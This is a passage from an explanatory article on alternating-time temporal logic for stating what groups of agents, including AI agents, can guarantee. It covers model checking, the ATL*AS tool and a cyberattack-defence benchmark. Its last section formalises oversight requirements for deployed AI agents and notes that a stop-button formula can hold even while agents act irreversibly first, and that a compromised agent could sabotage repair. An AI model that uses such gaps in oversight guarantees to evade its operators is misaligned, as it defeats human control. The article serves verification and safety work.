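# Alternating-time temporal logic as a specification language for what groups of AI agents can guarantee

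## What does it mean to say that a group of agents can guarantee something?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about, no matter what everyone else does. It belongs to the temporal logics, a family of languages that computer scientists use to write a system's requirements precisely enough for a program to check them. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a process in a computer, a robot, a person, or a language model that can run commands. The environment in which the other agents work is often treated as an agent too.

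Suppose that several software agents look after a server. "The server will recover" means that it recovers however events unfold. "The server could recover" is much weaker, since it is true if even one course of events leads to recovery. "The monitoring agent and the repair agent can make the server recover" means that these two agents have choices that lead to recovery whatever everybody else does. The pair may lack this ability even though recovery is possible, for example if a network operator must first grant them access. They may also have the ability but not use it, so that the server stays down. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby point out in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that older temporal logics can express that something "can arrive or will arrive", while a control problem is about whether certain agents can enforce it.

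### States, paths and the four temporal operators

A state is a complete snapshot of the system at one moment. A proposition is a basic statement that is either true or false in each state, such as "the server is running". A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before. Paths are infinite because many of the systems being modelled, such as servers and controllers, have no planned end. If a system does end, the modeller lets its last state repeat forever.

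Temporal operators turn statements about states into statements about paths. There are four, in the letters that Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, also use:

- X p ("next"): p is true in the next state of the path.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true in the present state or in some later one.
- G p ("always"): p is true in the present state and in every later one.
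- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later point, and p is true in every state before that point.

Of the last three operators, the other two can be defined using "until". F p is short for "true U p", and G p means that "not p" never comes about. Jamroga and Penczek use the example of two robots that push a carriage around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. On the path where the carriage keeps circling the track, F pos2 is true because the carriage reaches position 2. The operators can also be combined. G F pos2 is true because, from every point on the path, the carriage will reach position 2 again. F G pos0 is false because the carriage never settles at position 0 for good.

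A real system usually has many possible paths. In linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer systems in 1977, a system meets a requirement if all its paths do. LTL cannot express that something is merely possible. Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic from the early 1980s, puts "on all paths" or "on some path" in front of a temporal operator, so "the server will recover" and "the server could recover" are different formulas. CTL treats time as a tree, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* connects with the view that the past is fixed while the future may be open.

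### Closed and open systems

CTL treats all branches of the tree alike, regardless of whose choices produce them. That is adequate for a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. The behaviour of an open system also depends on its environment. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman separate the system's choices (internal nondeterminism) from the environment's (external nondeterminism). A model that keeps the two apart can be treated as a game between the system and the environment, and one can ask whether the system can choose so that a property holds whatever the environment chooses.

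Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference between CTL and ATL with the memory system of the Gigamax multiprocessor. Engineers had checked it for deadlocks, in which a processor is permanently cut off from a memory cell. The CTL specification required that at every moment some path lead to a state where the processor reads the cell, and some path to a state where it writes. A system can satisfy this even if the processor gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The ATL version requires that the processor be able to obtain access whatever the others do, and only this version is of much use to anyone who has to rely on that processor. Alur and colleagues call the CTL property "collaborative possibility" and the ATL property "adversarial possibility".

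### Where the logic came from

By 1997, researchers had already studied several engineering problems that involve a game. In supervisory control, for example, a machine has some events that a controller can influence and some that it cannot, and the task is to find a controller that keeps the machine within a set of safe states. Earlier work on such problems kept the formulas of LTL or CTL and gave them a new, game-like meaning for each problem. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, conference version 1997, journal version 2002) put the game into the formula instead. The control problem then becomes whether ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G safe is true, where the double brackets name the agent whose ability is in question.

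Marc Pauly developed a closely related logic through his interest in what he called social software, meaning voting procedures, methods for dividing a cake fairly and other social procedures that one might analyse as if they were programs. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, took from social choice theory the idea that a group is "effective" for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the result lies in that set. The resulting coalition logic has formulas [C]φ, meaning that the group C has a joint strategy for bringing about a next state in which φ is true. ATL writes this as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ, so basic coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only "next". Pauly's thesis, *Logic for Social Software* (2001), develops coalition logic at length and adds an operator for what a group can achieve at some time in the future, which brings it closer to ATL.

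*The Temporal Logic of Coalitional Goal Assignments in Concurrent Multiplayer Games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2022) says that ATL and coalition logic "appeared independently" and mentions philosophical predecessors, including Brown's modal logic of ability and the STIT logic of Belnap and Perloff. ATL began as a tool for verifying computer systems, where agents stood for processes running at the same time. Researchers on multi-agent systems only gradually adopted it as a standard language for describing long-term strategic ability.

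### Coalitions

A coalition is any set of agents whose joint ability we want to assess. Its members need not be allied, share a goal or even know of each other. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p means that coalition A has a joint strategy (one rule of action for each member) that ensures p is eventually true, whatever the other agents do. Formulas with G, X and U express the corresponding guarantees.

CTL's quantifiers for what could happen (on some path) and what will happen (on all paths) correspond to the coalition of all agents and the empty coalition, respectively. If A contains every agent, nobody is left to interfere, so the members can together steer the system along any path. ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F p is therefore true exactly when some path leads to p. If A is empty, it has no choices to make, so it can "guarantee" only what happens on all paths. A system with one agent has only these two coalitions,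 so ATL is then identical to CTL. A system with three agents has eight coalitions, and CTL has quantifiers for only two of them.

The phrase "whatever the others do" sets a high standard. Jamroga and Penczek compare it to worst-case analysis in a game where one side's win is the other side's loss. Enqvist and Goranko call it "a somewhat extreme perspective", since agents in the real world mix cooperation with competition and have aims of their own. A false ability claim means only that the coalition cannot force the result. The coalition may still get it regularly if the other agents are helpful or merely indifferent. A true claim holds even if the other agents are hostile, careless or broken, as long as the model includes everything they can do.

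### Concurrent game structures

That last condition makes the model important. ATL formulas are true or false in a concurrent game structure, a model in which all agents choose actions at once and the joint choice fixes the next state. It has six components:

- a finite, nonempty set of agents, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set of propositions;
- a labelling π, which gives for each state q the set π(q) of propositions true in q;
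- for each agent a and state q, a finite set d(a, q) of available actions, with at least one action in it;
- a transition function δ, which gives for each state q and each joint move, meaning one available action per agent, exactly one next state δ(q, α₁, …, αₖ).

Alur and colleagues number each agent's actions, whereas Jamroga and Penczek give them names. Nothing depends on this, and names are easier to read.

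The definition requires every agent to have an action at every step, so an agent with nothing to decide gets a single action, "wait". Since δ yields exactly one next state, the model contains no randomness. To represent a random failure, the modeller has to let an agent, usually the environment, decide whether it happens, and the logic then treats the failure in the same way as an opponent's choice. A joint move may combine any available actions, so one agent's choice never removes an option from another agent in the same step.

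In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) explains why the next state should depend on the joint move rather than on a list of what each agent can bring about. If one agent can act to bring about one state and a second agent can act to bring about another, the list leaves open what happens when both act together. In the carriage example, each of the two robots can push or wait, and they push from opposite sides with equal force. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays where it is; if only one pushes, it moves. Neither robot alone can get the carriage to a position of its choice, because the other can always cancel the movement. But each still has some power. For example, Robot 1 can keep a carriage that starts at position 0 from ever reaching position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2.

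In an earlier kind of model for ATL, the alternating transition system, each agent picked a set of states, and these sets always had to share exactly one state, which became the next state. Pauly's thesis describes a game that does not fit this model. Two generals decide separately whether to attack in the morning or in the evening, and they win only if they choose the same time. Whichever time one general chooses, both victory and defeat remain possible, so each general's set would have to contain both states, and the sets would share two states instead of one. Splitting victory and defeat into several states that look alike avoids the problem. A concurrent game structure doesn't need this split, because δ is a table with one entry for each of the four pairs of choices.

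The price is the size of the table. Its number of entries is the sum, over all states, of the product of the agents' numbers of available actions:

m = Σ over q in Q of |d(1, q)| × … × |d(k, q)|

Ten agents with two actions each already produce 1,024 joint moves in a single state.

Many systems are simpler because the agents take turns. Alur and colleagues call a structure turn-based synchronous if in every state at most one agent has more than one action. Their example is a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller. The train decides whether to request entry, the controller grants, refuses or delays, and a train with permission may enter or give the permission up. They require, among other things, that the controller can keep out any train without permission and that it can never force a waiting train to enter. CTL can express only that there is a path on which the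 train stays outside, not whose decision that is.

### The repair example

A small example with three agents uses the same kind of structure. An environment E causes one of two faults in a service. A triage agent T sees the fault and raises one of two flags. A repair agent D then applies one of two fixes. The fix that matches the fault restores the service, and the other brings it down. Either result is final. T and D could be two AI agents in an operations team, where T reads the error logs and D has permission to change the configuration.

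| State | Situation | Who chooses | Actions and next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | no fault yet | E | fault 1 → s1; fault 2 → s2 |
| s1 | fault 1, no flag | T | flag 1 → t11; flag 2 → t12 |
| s2 | fault 2, no flag | T | flag 1 → t21; flag 2 → t22 |
| t11 | fault 1, flag 1 | D | fix 1 → ok; fix 2 → down |
| t12 | fault 1, flag 2 | D | fix 1 → ok; fix 2 → down |
| t21 | fault 2, flag 1 | D | fix 1 → down; fix 2 → ok |
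| t22 | fault 2, flag 2 | D | fix 1 → down; fix 2 → ok |
| ok | service restored | no one | all wait → ok |
| down | service lost | no one | all wait → down |

The name of each t-state gives the fault first and the flag second, so in t12 fault 1 has occurred and T has raised flag 2. If a row does not list an agent, that agent waits. For instance, one joint move in q0 is "E causes fault 1, T waits, D waits". Seven states have two joint moves each and the two final states have one each, for a total of 9 states and 16 joint moves. The two propositions, "ok" and "down", are each true only in the state of the same name.

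Eight paths start from q0, one for each combination of fault, flag and fix. All of them reach a final state after three steps, four in ok and four in down. So the service could recover, but it won't necessarily do so.

The rows for t11 and t12 lead to the same results, as do the rows for t21 and t22, so the flag doesn't affect whether a fix works. It can matter only as a message to D. The rules also allow T to raise a flag that doesn't match the fault, whether by mistake or to mislead.

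Somebody who is about to put T and D in charge of a service would want to know several things about them:

- Can D alone guarantee that the service ends up in ok, whatever fault occurs and whichever flag T raises? In ATL this is ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok.
- Can T alone guarantee it, by choosing the right flag?
- Can T and D guarantee it together, and if so, do they need to agree beforehand on what the flags mean?
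- Could one of them, if it malfunctioned or someone took control of it, make sure that the service never recovers, however well the other one behaves?

The answers may depend on what D can see when its turn comes. In standard ATL, every agent always knows the exact state of the whole system, so D would know the fault itself and could ignore the flag. In practice, a repair agent might receive only the flag.

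## How is a coalition formula evaluated, and when is memory unnecessary?

A computer can answer the questions about T and D from the table of the repair example, given an exact definition of when a coalition formula is true in a state. The definition must specify which formulas are allowed, which strategies a coalition may use, and which paths a strategy must succeed on.

### The formulas of ATL and ATL∗

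An ATL formula takes one of three forms:

- a proposition, such as ok;
- ¬φ ("not φ") or φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ"), where φ and ψ are shorter ATL formulas;
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ or ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ, where A is a coalition and φ and ψ are again ATL formulas.

"And" (∧) and "if ... then" (→) are abbreviations, as in ordinary logic, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ true U φ. G needs its own entry because "always p" is the same as "never not-p" on a single path, but the corresponding coalition formulas differ. ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F¬p means that A can't make p fail, while ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gp means that A can keep p true. If A has no influence over p, the first formula is usually true and the second false.

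Laroussinie and colleagues proved that ATL, even with G included, cannot express the operator "release", the counterpart of "until". Release requires ψ to stay true up to and including the moment when φ becomes true, or forever if φ never does. LTL and CTL can express this as a disjunction of an "always" formula and an "until" formula. This does not work in ATL, because a coalition may be able to guarantee that one of two things happens without being able to guarantee either one in particular. Laroussinie and colleagues therefore add "release" to the language, which does not make formulas harder to check.

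Formulas can nest, since φ may itself contain coalitions. For example, ⟨⟨T⟩⟩X⟨⟨D⟩⟩X ok is true in s1 if T can move to a state in which D can then force ok. The inner formula starts a new game in which every agent, including T, is free to choose a new strategy.

ATL requires a coalition directly in front of every temporal operator. The richer logic ATL∗ drops this requirement and allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. For example, Alur and colleagues give the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F G ¬request ∨ G F grant), which means that agent a can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. ATL cannot express this. ATL⁺ lies between the two logics. It allows "and", "or" and "not" between simple temporal formulas, as in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered), but does not allow one temporal operator directly inside another.

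### Strategies and outcomes

A history is a finite, nonempty sequence of states ending in the present state. A strategy for agent a is a function σₐ that assigns to every history q₀…qₙ one of the actions available to a in qₙ. Every agent has perfect information, because the states in a history are global states, and perfect recall, because the function takes the whole history as input. A joint strategy σ_A for coalition A consists of one strategy for each member.

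The outcomes of σ_A from a state q, written out(q, σ_A), are all the paths that can occur from q when, at each step, every member of A takes the action its strategy prescribes for the history so far. The other agents may take any action available to them.

In the repair example, suppose D always applies fix 1. Four paths from q0 remain possible, one for each combination of fault and flag, and two of them end in down. If D instead applies the fix that matches the fault, there are also four possible paths, and all of them end in ok.

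Write λ[i] for the state at position i of a path λ, counting from 0. The truth clauses for coalition formulas are then:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ is true in q if A has a joint strategy σ_A such that, on every path λ in out(q, σ_A), φ is true in λ[1].
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ is true in q if A has a joint strategy σ_A such that, on every path λ in out(q, σ_A), φ is true in λ[i] for all i ≥ 0.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ is true in q if A has a joint strategy σ_A such that every path λ in out(q, σ_A) has a position i ≥ 0 where ψ is true in λ[i] and φ is true in λ[j] for all j from 0 up to i − 1.

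ATL∗ has a single clause for all coalition formulas. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in state q if the coalition A has a joint strategy such that ψ, read as an LTL formula about paths, is true on every outcome of that strategy.

### One strategy against every behaviour

Each clause begins with "there is a joint strategy", followed by "on every path", so the coalition first fixes one strategy, which must then succeed against everything the others might do. Alur and colleagues describe this as a game between a protagonist, who moves for the members of A, and an antagonist, who moves for everyone else. In each round the protagonist chooses first and the antagonist replies. A's members can react to what the others did in earlier rounds, since the history contains it, but not to what the others are doing in the same round.

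The order matters most when agents act at the same time. Suppose that two players each choose 1 or 2, and p becomes true if they choose the same number. Player 1 cannot force p, because player 2 might choose the other number. Player 2 cannot prevent p either, because player 1 might match. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬p are both false. When A has no strategy for a goal, it follows only that for each choice by A, the others have a reply that defeats it. Laroussinie and colleagues call this a co-strategy. To use it, the others would have to see A's choice before making their own.

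If the agents take turns, they do see it. In a turn-based structure, either A can force its goal or the remaining agents can prevent it, which game theorists call determinacy. The repair example is turn-based, so if a coalition cannot guarantee ok, the other agents have a strategy that keeps the service from ever recovering.

Another example from Alur and colleagues shows that what agents can guarantee may depend on who sees what within a single step. A process controls a variable x, which it can switch from false to true, and its environment controls a variable y. In the first model, the environment sets y without seeing what the process is doing in that step. In the second, it can also choose the action "give y the new value of x". Both models have the same states and paths, so no CTL formula can tell them apart, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal at all times.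 Knowing everything a system might do is therefore not enough to determine what its agents can guarantee.

### Working backwards from the goal

The truth clauses refer to all strategies, of which there are infinitely many because there are infinitely many histories. Model checking avoids searching through them by working backwards, one step at a time, using a single operation, Pre. For a coalition A and a set S of states, Pre(A, S) is the set of states from which A can force the next state to lie in S. A state q belongs to this set if the members of A have actions in q such that δ leads into S whatever the others do. Control theorists call these states the controllable predecessors of S.

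In a turn-based structure, q passes the test if a member of A has the choice in q and at least one successor of q lies in S, or if someone else has the choice and all successors lie in S.

The step from one move to the long run rests on three equivalences:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ)

A coalition A can eventually bring about φ exactly if φ is already true or A can force a next state from which it can eventually bring about φ. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) explains equivalences like this one as a way to split a long-term plan into a good opening move and a suitable follow-up. It also shows that some of these equivalences fail when agents have only partial information.

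Logicians call these fixpoint equivalences, because the set of states in which the formula is true appears on both sides. Such an equation can have several solutions. In the repair example, the set of all nine states solves the equation for ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok, even though D can do nothing for a service that is already down. The state down is in that set only because its next state, also down, is in it. For F and U the correct solution is the smallest one, which rules out this circularity. For G it is the largest, because G requires only that the coalition can stay among good states forever.

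The algorithm's starting set determines which solution it finds. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ, it starts with the states where φ is true and repeatedly adds all states in Pre(A, S), where S is the current set, until nothing new appears. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ, it starts with the states where ψ is true and adds states in Pre(A, S) only if φ is true in them. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ, it starts with all states where φ is true and repeatedly removes those from which A cannot force the next state to stay in the set. Each computation stops because there are finitely many states and the set either only grows or only shrinks. For nested formulas, the algorithm evaluates the innermost part first, marks the states where it is true, and then treats it as a proposition.

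### The repair example under perfect information

For ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok the set grows as follows:

| Round | States added | Why D can force the next state into the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ok | the goal is already true |
| 1 | t11, t12, t21, t22 | D chooses, and one of the two fixes leads to ok |
| 2 | s1, s2 | T chooses, but both flags lead to states in the set |
| 3 | q0 | E chooses, but both faults lead to states in the set |
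| 4 | none | down leads only to itself |

The final set contains q0, so D alone can guarantee the repair, whatever fault E causes and whichever flag T raises.

The computation for ⟨⟨T⟩⟩F ok stops immediately at {ok}, because the only way into ok is through one of the four t-states, where D chooses the fix and could choose the wrong one. T alone therefore cannot guarantee the repair from any other state. D can guarantee it without T's help, so T and D together can too, since a larger coalition can always do whatever a smaller one inside it can.

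We can answer the question about sabotage with the same method. For ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G ¬ok, the algorithm starts with the eight states other than ok and removes none, because D can always choose the wrong fix. An attacker who took control of D could therefore keep the service down permanently. For ⟨⟨T⟩⟩G ¬ok, the algorithm first removes the four t-states, where D could apply the right fix, then s1 and s2, then q0. Only down is left, so a compromised T is harmless as long as D plays well.

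D's winning strategy is to apply fix 1 in t11 and fix 2 in t21, but the flag is the same in both states, so a repair agent that received only the flag could not follow it. Anyone who relied on the results above would miss this and conclude that T is unnecessary and that its flags need no agreed meaning.

### When the current state is enough

D's winning strategy is memoryless, since it depends only on the present state. Whenever ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ is true, the backward computation gives A a memoryless strategy. States where φ holds join the set in round 0. Any other state joins in a later round, and only if A has a joint action there that leads to states from earlier rounds, whatever the others do. If A always takes this action, the round number falls with every step until the system reaches φ. In the repair example it falls from 3 in q0 to 0 in ok. The same argument works for "until". For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ,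 the members take any joint action that is certain to keep the system in the final set.

A coalition that has yet to reach φ has the same task ahead of it however it arrived at the present state, because that state fixes everything that can still happen. Alur and colleagues observe that a "control map", which assigns an action to each state and stores nothing, is therefore enough to implement any strategy that ATL requires. An ATL formula is true in a state under perfect information and perfect recall if and only if it is true there when agents may use only memoryless strategies. Bulling and Jamroga call this equivalence a folk result and extend the proof to models with infinitely many states.

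With ATL∗ the past can matter, because a goal may have several parts and the coalition may have already completed some of them. Bulling and Jamroga use the example of a robot that can either clean or deliver a package, and whose goal is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered). A robot with memory does one job, returns to its starting state and does the other. A memoryless robot has to take the same action every time it is in the starting state, so it repeats one job and never does the other.

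One can try to put the same goal into ATL by describing it in stages:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩F((clean ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F delivered) ∨ (delivered ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F clean))

The two formulas are equivalent for an agent with perfect recall. For the memoryless robot, the original formula is false because no single memoryless strategy completes both jobs. The staged formula is true because the robot can do each job, and the inner ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ lets it adopt a new strategy after the first.

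Alur and colleagues point out that if a coalition has a winning strategy for an ATL∗ goal in a finite structure, it has one that needs only a finite amount of information about the past, and one bit is enough for the robot.

Memory also becomes necessary if the modeller adds fairness constraints, which exclude paths on which some agent neglects an option forever. In the railway crossing from the first section, the train alone cannot guarantee that it will eventually enter, because the controller may refuse every request. A fairness constraint can require the controller to grant permission infinitely often if it gets infinitely many opportunities to do so. The train can then guarantee entry by asking again after each refusal. A weaker constraint, which applies only if the opportunity eventually remains open forever, does not help the train, because each refusal returns it to a state with no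 request to grant.

### What the computation costs

Alur and colleagues proved that an algorithm can check an ATL formula of length l in time O(m·l), where m is the size of the transition table. To get this bound, they convert the structure into a turn-based game between the coalition and its opponents. Each joint choice of the coalition becomes an extra position, from which the opponents select the next state. The game's size is at most a constant multiple of m, and a known method solves such games in linear time.

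Replacing CTL's "on some path" with ATL's "whatever the others do" leaves the bound unchanged, but the two logics differ when the formula is fixed. Checking a fixed CTL formula comes down to finding routes through a graph, which needs very little working memory. Checking a fixed ATL formula is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because the algorithm has to alternate between "some successor" and "all successors".

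Richer goals raise the price steeply:

| Logic | Cost of model checking under perfect information |
|---|---|
| ATL | O(m·l) |
| ATL with w weak fairness constraints | O(m²·w³·l) |
| ATL with w strong fairness constraints | time m^O(w)·l; complete for polynomial space |
| ATL∗ | complete for doubly exponential time |

Doubly exponential means that the running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. The algorithm translates the path formula into a potentially enormous automaton, a machine that reads a path state by state and tracks whether the formula can still come true. No algorithm can avoid such growth in general, because ATL∗ model checking includes the problem of deciding whether some program can meet a given LTL requirement in every environment, which is already known to be this hard. For formulas of limited length, the running time is again polynomial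 in the size of the model.

The result for ATL is linear in the length of the full transition table, which hardly anyone writes down. Engineers describe a system by its variables and rules, and the number of states is typically exponential in the length of that description. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states. Each added agent also increases the number of joint moves.

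How hard it is to evaluate a formula depends on how the input describes the model. Laroussinie and colleagues studied structures that give the transitions as a list of conditions on the agents' choices, without a row for every joint move. Even a single application of Pre is then difficult, because it requires deciding whether the coalition has a choice that makes a logical condition true for all choices of the others. The full problem is complete for Δ₃ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it received instant answers to questions of that kind. An earlier analysis put the problem in a lower class because it handled negation incorrectly, equating a coalition's inability to enforce an outcome with the opponents having a strategy to prevent it.

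Descriptions in a programming-style language can be even more compact. *No big deal* (2012) cites a result by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge that ATL model checking takes exponential time for models written in a simplified version of the reactive modules language. The paper itself proposes adding a set of roles to the concurrent game structure, which makes the models smaller without changing the meaning of ATL.

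A more common remedy is symbolic model checking, which stores a set of states as a logical expression that is true of exactly those states. The expression "the server is running" can represent a million states. Programs usually store these expressions as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs on which they can compute unions, intersections and Pre directly. MOCHA, an early ATL model checker, worked this way. The method often helps a great deal, but the diagrams are not guaranteed to stay small.

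### ATL∗AS

For almost 25 years after the journal article on ATL and ATL∗, no dedicated tool existed for the full language of ATL∗. *ATL∗AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli, 2026) presents the first one. The tool handles both infinite paths and finite ones, which end in a designated final state.

To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ on infinite paths, ATL∗AS translates ψ into an automaton and runs it alongside the system. A position in the resulting game consists of a system state and an automaton state. The automaton state serves as memory. For the cleaning robot, it would record that the room is clean but the package is still waiting. At each position, the coalition picks a joint action, then the opponents pick theirs. Each position has a number, and the coalition wins if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. This is a parity game, for which efficient symbolic algorithms exist. For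 finite paths, a simpler automaton is enough, and the coalition only has to avoid ending a run with ψ unfulfilled.

In the first test, a coalition had to drive a counter to its maximum on finite runs. On an ordinary desktop processor with 16 GB of memory, a version that listed states one by one took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic version handled more than 3 million in under an hour and a half. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F counter_max already belongs to plain ATL, so this test measured the effect of having many states and had little to do with the extra expressive power of ATL∗.

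The second test kept the model at about 1,000 states and lengthened the formula by requiring the counter to pass through more values in order. Running time rose slowly up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. At 19 values, every available program for building the automaton ran out of resources. Long ATL∗ formulas were therefore hard to check even on a very small model, as the theory predicts. The tool was often several orders of magnitude slower on infinite paths.

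For comparison, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli used MCMAS-SL[1G], a checker for a more general strategy logic that can express ATL∗ formulas. Several processes compete for a shared resource, and the requirement is that each can ensure it never waits forever.

| Processes | Time with ATL∗AS | Time with MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 1.6 seconds | 4 seconds |
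| 4 | 3.2 seconds | 3.9 minutes |
| 5 | 6.9 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 6 | 21 seconds | 16.9 hours |

The older tool is slightly faster with two processes, but ATL∗AS is about 2,800 times faster with six. The largest of these models has only 257 states, so the results are much better evidence that ATL∗AS improves on the older tool than that it can handle large systems.

The most realistic test is a security scenario with five servers, one attacker and two automated defenders who share a budget. The attacker can scan a server, exploit a weakness and escalate its privileges. The defenders can monitor a server, remove malicious processes or restore the machine, and their actions use up the budget. The tool checked versions with over a million states in less than an hour. It also computed the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee that any success by the attacker is undone by the end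 of a ten-step run. This budget was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders use to turn warning signs into a level of suspicion.

ATL∗AS assumes perfect information, but real defenders would not see everything the attacker does. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli approximate this limited view by restricting the defenders' actions. Each defender has a suspicion level for each server, which changes with what monitoring reveals and determines which countermeasures are available. This stops a defender from restoring a server without any sign of trouble. However, a strategy is still a function of the full history of global states, so a defender's choice of which available action to take, such as which server to monitor, can depend on where the attacker really is. A budget of 10 units may therefore be too small for defenders who have to find the attacker first.

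## Which requirements on deployed agents can the logic state, and what do they leave unsaid?

Many requirements on deployed agents follow one of six patterns. The examples in this table come from an imaginary company where several AI agents run an online service under a human operator and a human reviewer.

| Requirement | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The repair team can finish the job. | ⟨⟨team⟩⟩F done | The team has a joint strategy that leads to a finished job, whatever everyone else does. |
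| The security agents can keep customer data inside the network. | ⟨⟨security⟩⟩G ¬leaked | The security agents have a joint strategy under which no leak ever occurs. |
| The coding agent cannot delete the database. | ¬⟨⟨coder⟩⟩F deleted | The coding agent has no strategy that leads to deletion whatever the others do. |
| The operator can stop the agents at any time. | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped | In every state the system can reach, the operator has a strategy that leads to a stop. |
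| The monitoring agent can always get at the logs. | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨monitor⟩⟩F read | In every state the system can reach, the monitoring agent can make sure that it eventually reads the logs. |
| The reviewer decides whether a requested change goes live. | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (requested → (⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩F live ∧ ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩G ¬live)) | After every request, the reviewer can put the change live and can also keep it out forever. |

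The empty coalition can guarantee only what happens on all paths, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G means "in every state the system can reach". Without this prefix, the operator's formula would concern only the present state, so it would be true of a system whose operator can press a stop button now but loses the connection an hour later.

The access requirement has the same form as Alur and colleagues' requirement for a processor a in the Gigamax memory system: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write). The weaker CTL specification, under which a may need the other processors' help, differs only in its coalition: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F write). The ATL version also remains true when engineers combine components. If a component can guarantee a result on its own, it can still do so inside a larger system, whereas a result that is merely possible for the component may become impossible there. This helps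 anyone who adds agents to a running system, provided that the original model let the environment do everything the new agents can do.

The reviewer's formula adapts a requirement for the railway crossing. A train outside the gate must be able to reach a state where it has requested entry and the controller can either grant permission or withhold it forever. Alur and colleagues note that neither CTL nor its extension CTL∗ can express this requirement.

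Other requirements forbid such power. In a contract-signing protocol, Alice and Bob exchange signatures over the internet. One central requirement in *On Defendability of Security Properties* (2014) is balancedness, which means that Bob never gets into a position where he alone decides whether the contract takes effect. In ATL, this is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬(⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F signed ∧ ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩G ¬signed). Security protocols were an early use of ATL. In *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols* (2003), Kremer and Raskin wrote the requirements on such protocols as ATL formulas and checked them with MOCHA.

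### Getting the job done safely

The service guarantee ⟨⟨team⟩⟩F done sets no deadline, so a strategy that takes ten years satisfies it. To require a result within two steps, one can write done ∨ ⟨⟨team⟩⟩X(done ∨ ⟨⟨team⟩⟩X done). The original guarantee also allows done to stop holding after the team achieves it. To require that the team can then preserve the result, one can write ⟨⟨team⟩⟩F ⟨⟨team⟩⟩G done.

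An agent may be able to meet a safety guarantee by doing nothing. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) describes two vehicles at an intersection. Each can drive or wait, and they crash if both drive at the same time. Either vehicle can avoid a crash by waiting forever, but it can't guarantee that it will ever get across, because the other might always make the same choice.

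A specification can require two abilities separately without requiring a single strategy that achieves both goals. Suppose agent a can either hold back a software update, which is safe, or release it untested, which is not. Then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G safe and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F released are both true, even though the agent cannot release the update safely. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ safe U (released ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G safe) requires the agent to be able to release the update and maintain safety throughout.

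### What a stop button guarantees

Policy documents ask for more than an operator who can stop the agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human oversight requires "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", and developers should build mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input. A duty to pause concerns what the agents will do, so the formula needs only the empty coalition: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(checkpoint → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X paused).

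*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them when necessary. It warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, which may act at superhuman speed and take irreversible actions.

The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped would not expose these problems. It can be true even if the agents do great damage first, because F requires only that the stop comes eventually. A stronger requirement is:

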